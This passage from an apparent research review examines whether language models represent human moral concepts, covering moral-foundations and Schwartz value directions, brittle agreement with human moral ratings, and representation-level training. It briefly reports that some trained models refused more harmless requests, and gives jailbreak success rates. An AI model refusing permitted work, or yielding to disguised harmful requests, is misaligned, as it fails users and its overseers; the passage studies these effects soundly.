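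As a control, the researchers built a similarity table from the length of each description. On new actions, agents using this table made an average of 438 immoral choices out of 1,000, compared with 18 for agents using people's similarity ratings. But people may rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, their ratings already contain some of the moral judgment that the agent is supposed to learn.

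The benefit was also much smaller for capable models. When nine large language models chose the actions themselves, most made less than one immoral choice on average, and the correlation between human-likeness and their scores was only 0.10. The task was probably too easy for them. All the actions also came from one category of an ethics dataset, and the ratings came from people in the United States.

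### Moral concepts in language models

Most of the evidence on human-like concepts concerns concrete things such as animals, tools and food. Alignment by default requires a system to represent what people value, and the emotion words in the 77-model survey are only slightly closer to that. Wynn's similarity ratings allow one of the few direct comparisons between models and people on moral material. GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, at 0.40, although its prompt asked how "related" two actions were while people judged how similar they were.

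Several recent studies test whether models internally represent the categories of moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on distinct concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short scenarios to find a direction for each concern in the representations of 14 models. In all seven models trained only to predict text, Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern lay farther along its direction than a baseline of ordinary social norms. This was true for all five concerns, though some of the differences were small. The distinctions therefore didn't depend on later training in how to behave.

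Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion after testing 23 models. They divided each concern into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, and averaged the activations for the most typical actions of each. If a model represents the two as opposites, the cosine similarity between the averages should be negative. It averaged −0.75 for sanctity and degradation, but 0.31 for care and harm and 0.65 for authority and subversion. An action's closeness to its category's average also correlated only weakly with human typicality ratings, at 0.37 on average and never above 0.55.

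These findings are compatible, because Yu and colleagues tested whether a model recognizes what a moral issue is about, while Li and colleagues tested whether it separates the good side from the bad. Comforting a child and hitting one both concern a child's welfare, so a model could place them close together and still separate both from questions of loyalty. The low typicality scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each human judgment came from a single person, which limits how high any correlation could be, and because cosine similarity reflects everything else in a vector along with typicality, as it did for robins and penguins.

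It is less clear how the concerns relate to one another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found distinct directions for the concerns in three small models, but these overlapped far more than the directions for non-moral concepts (average cosines of 0.26 and 0.013). The study found no sign of the division that the theory predicts between concerns about individuals and concerns about groups. However, its test could not have given a significant result, because six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways.

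In another theory, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged values in a circle, where compatible values such as benevolence and universalism are neighbours and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity are far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) placed 20 values on this circle at intervals of 18 degrees, so that the expected similarity is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. In a model with 9 billion parameters, the similarities among the best set of value directions correlated with these predictions at 0.51 before instruction tuning and 0.33 after. For the raw activations, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.13. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also found clusters of values that fit Schwartz's theory.

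Larger models in the same family fitted the circle better, but more capable models didn't always fit it better. Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models, scored 0.38, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B at 0.41. The scores measure fit to a theory rather than to people's judgments of how the values relate, so a low score could also reflect a fault in the theory.

### Right answers without the structure

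A model can give human-like moral answers without having the corresponding concept. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or even one letter. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Its ratings did shift for some other changes, such as when "broke the hand" of a wounded fighter became "took the hand". The model is small and no longer current, and it may have treated some of the odd sentences as typing errors. Still, agreement with people on familiar scenarios overstated how well the model followed the scenarios' meaning.

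Li and colleagues used the same 251,334 human judgments to train four models in two ways. The first method rewarded answers that matched the judgments, which quickly improved the models' moral answers but left the similarities among their representations almost unchanged. The second adjusted the representations, rather than the answers, to make actions that people judged alike more similar. This raised the correlation with the human pattern of similarities from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, but the answers improved only slightly or not at all.

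The models trained on structure then became better at resisting disguised harmful requests, while those trained on answers became worse. On a standard test, such requests succeeded against one model, Qwen3 8B, 26% of the time before training, 15% after training on structure and 38% after training on answers. Training on shuffled judgments produced about a fifth of the improvement, so most of it depended on the pattern in the human judgments. The three Qwen models also refused more harmless requests, which suggests that some of the gain was general caution. This is the most direct evidence so far that human-like moral representations can make a model safer, though it comes from one research group and the trained models' match with people was still low.

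### Having a value concept and acting on it

A model could represent a value without giving it any weight in its choices, just as a fraudster can understand honesty well enough to imitate it. Yu and colleagues added the direction for a concern such as care to a model's activations, which made the model endorse that concern more strongly on a moral questionnaire. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This worked in nearly every combination of model and concern. The presence of a direction for care therefore doesn't determine whether a model's answers favor care or oppose it.

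The method of changing a model's answers also matters. Abootorabi and colleagues found that directions optimized only to produce the desired answers worked about as well for the chosen value as directions taken from the model's own activations, so a developer who checked only that value could not tell the two apart. But the optimized directions hardly matched Schwartz's circle, and their effects on related values were less predictable.

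These experiments measured answers to questionnaires and multiple-choice questions. An AI that pursues goals over many steps would also have to keep using the concept when nobody asks about it and when the AI could score well another way.
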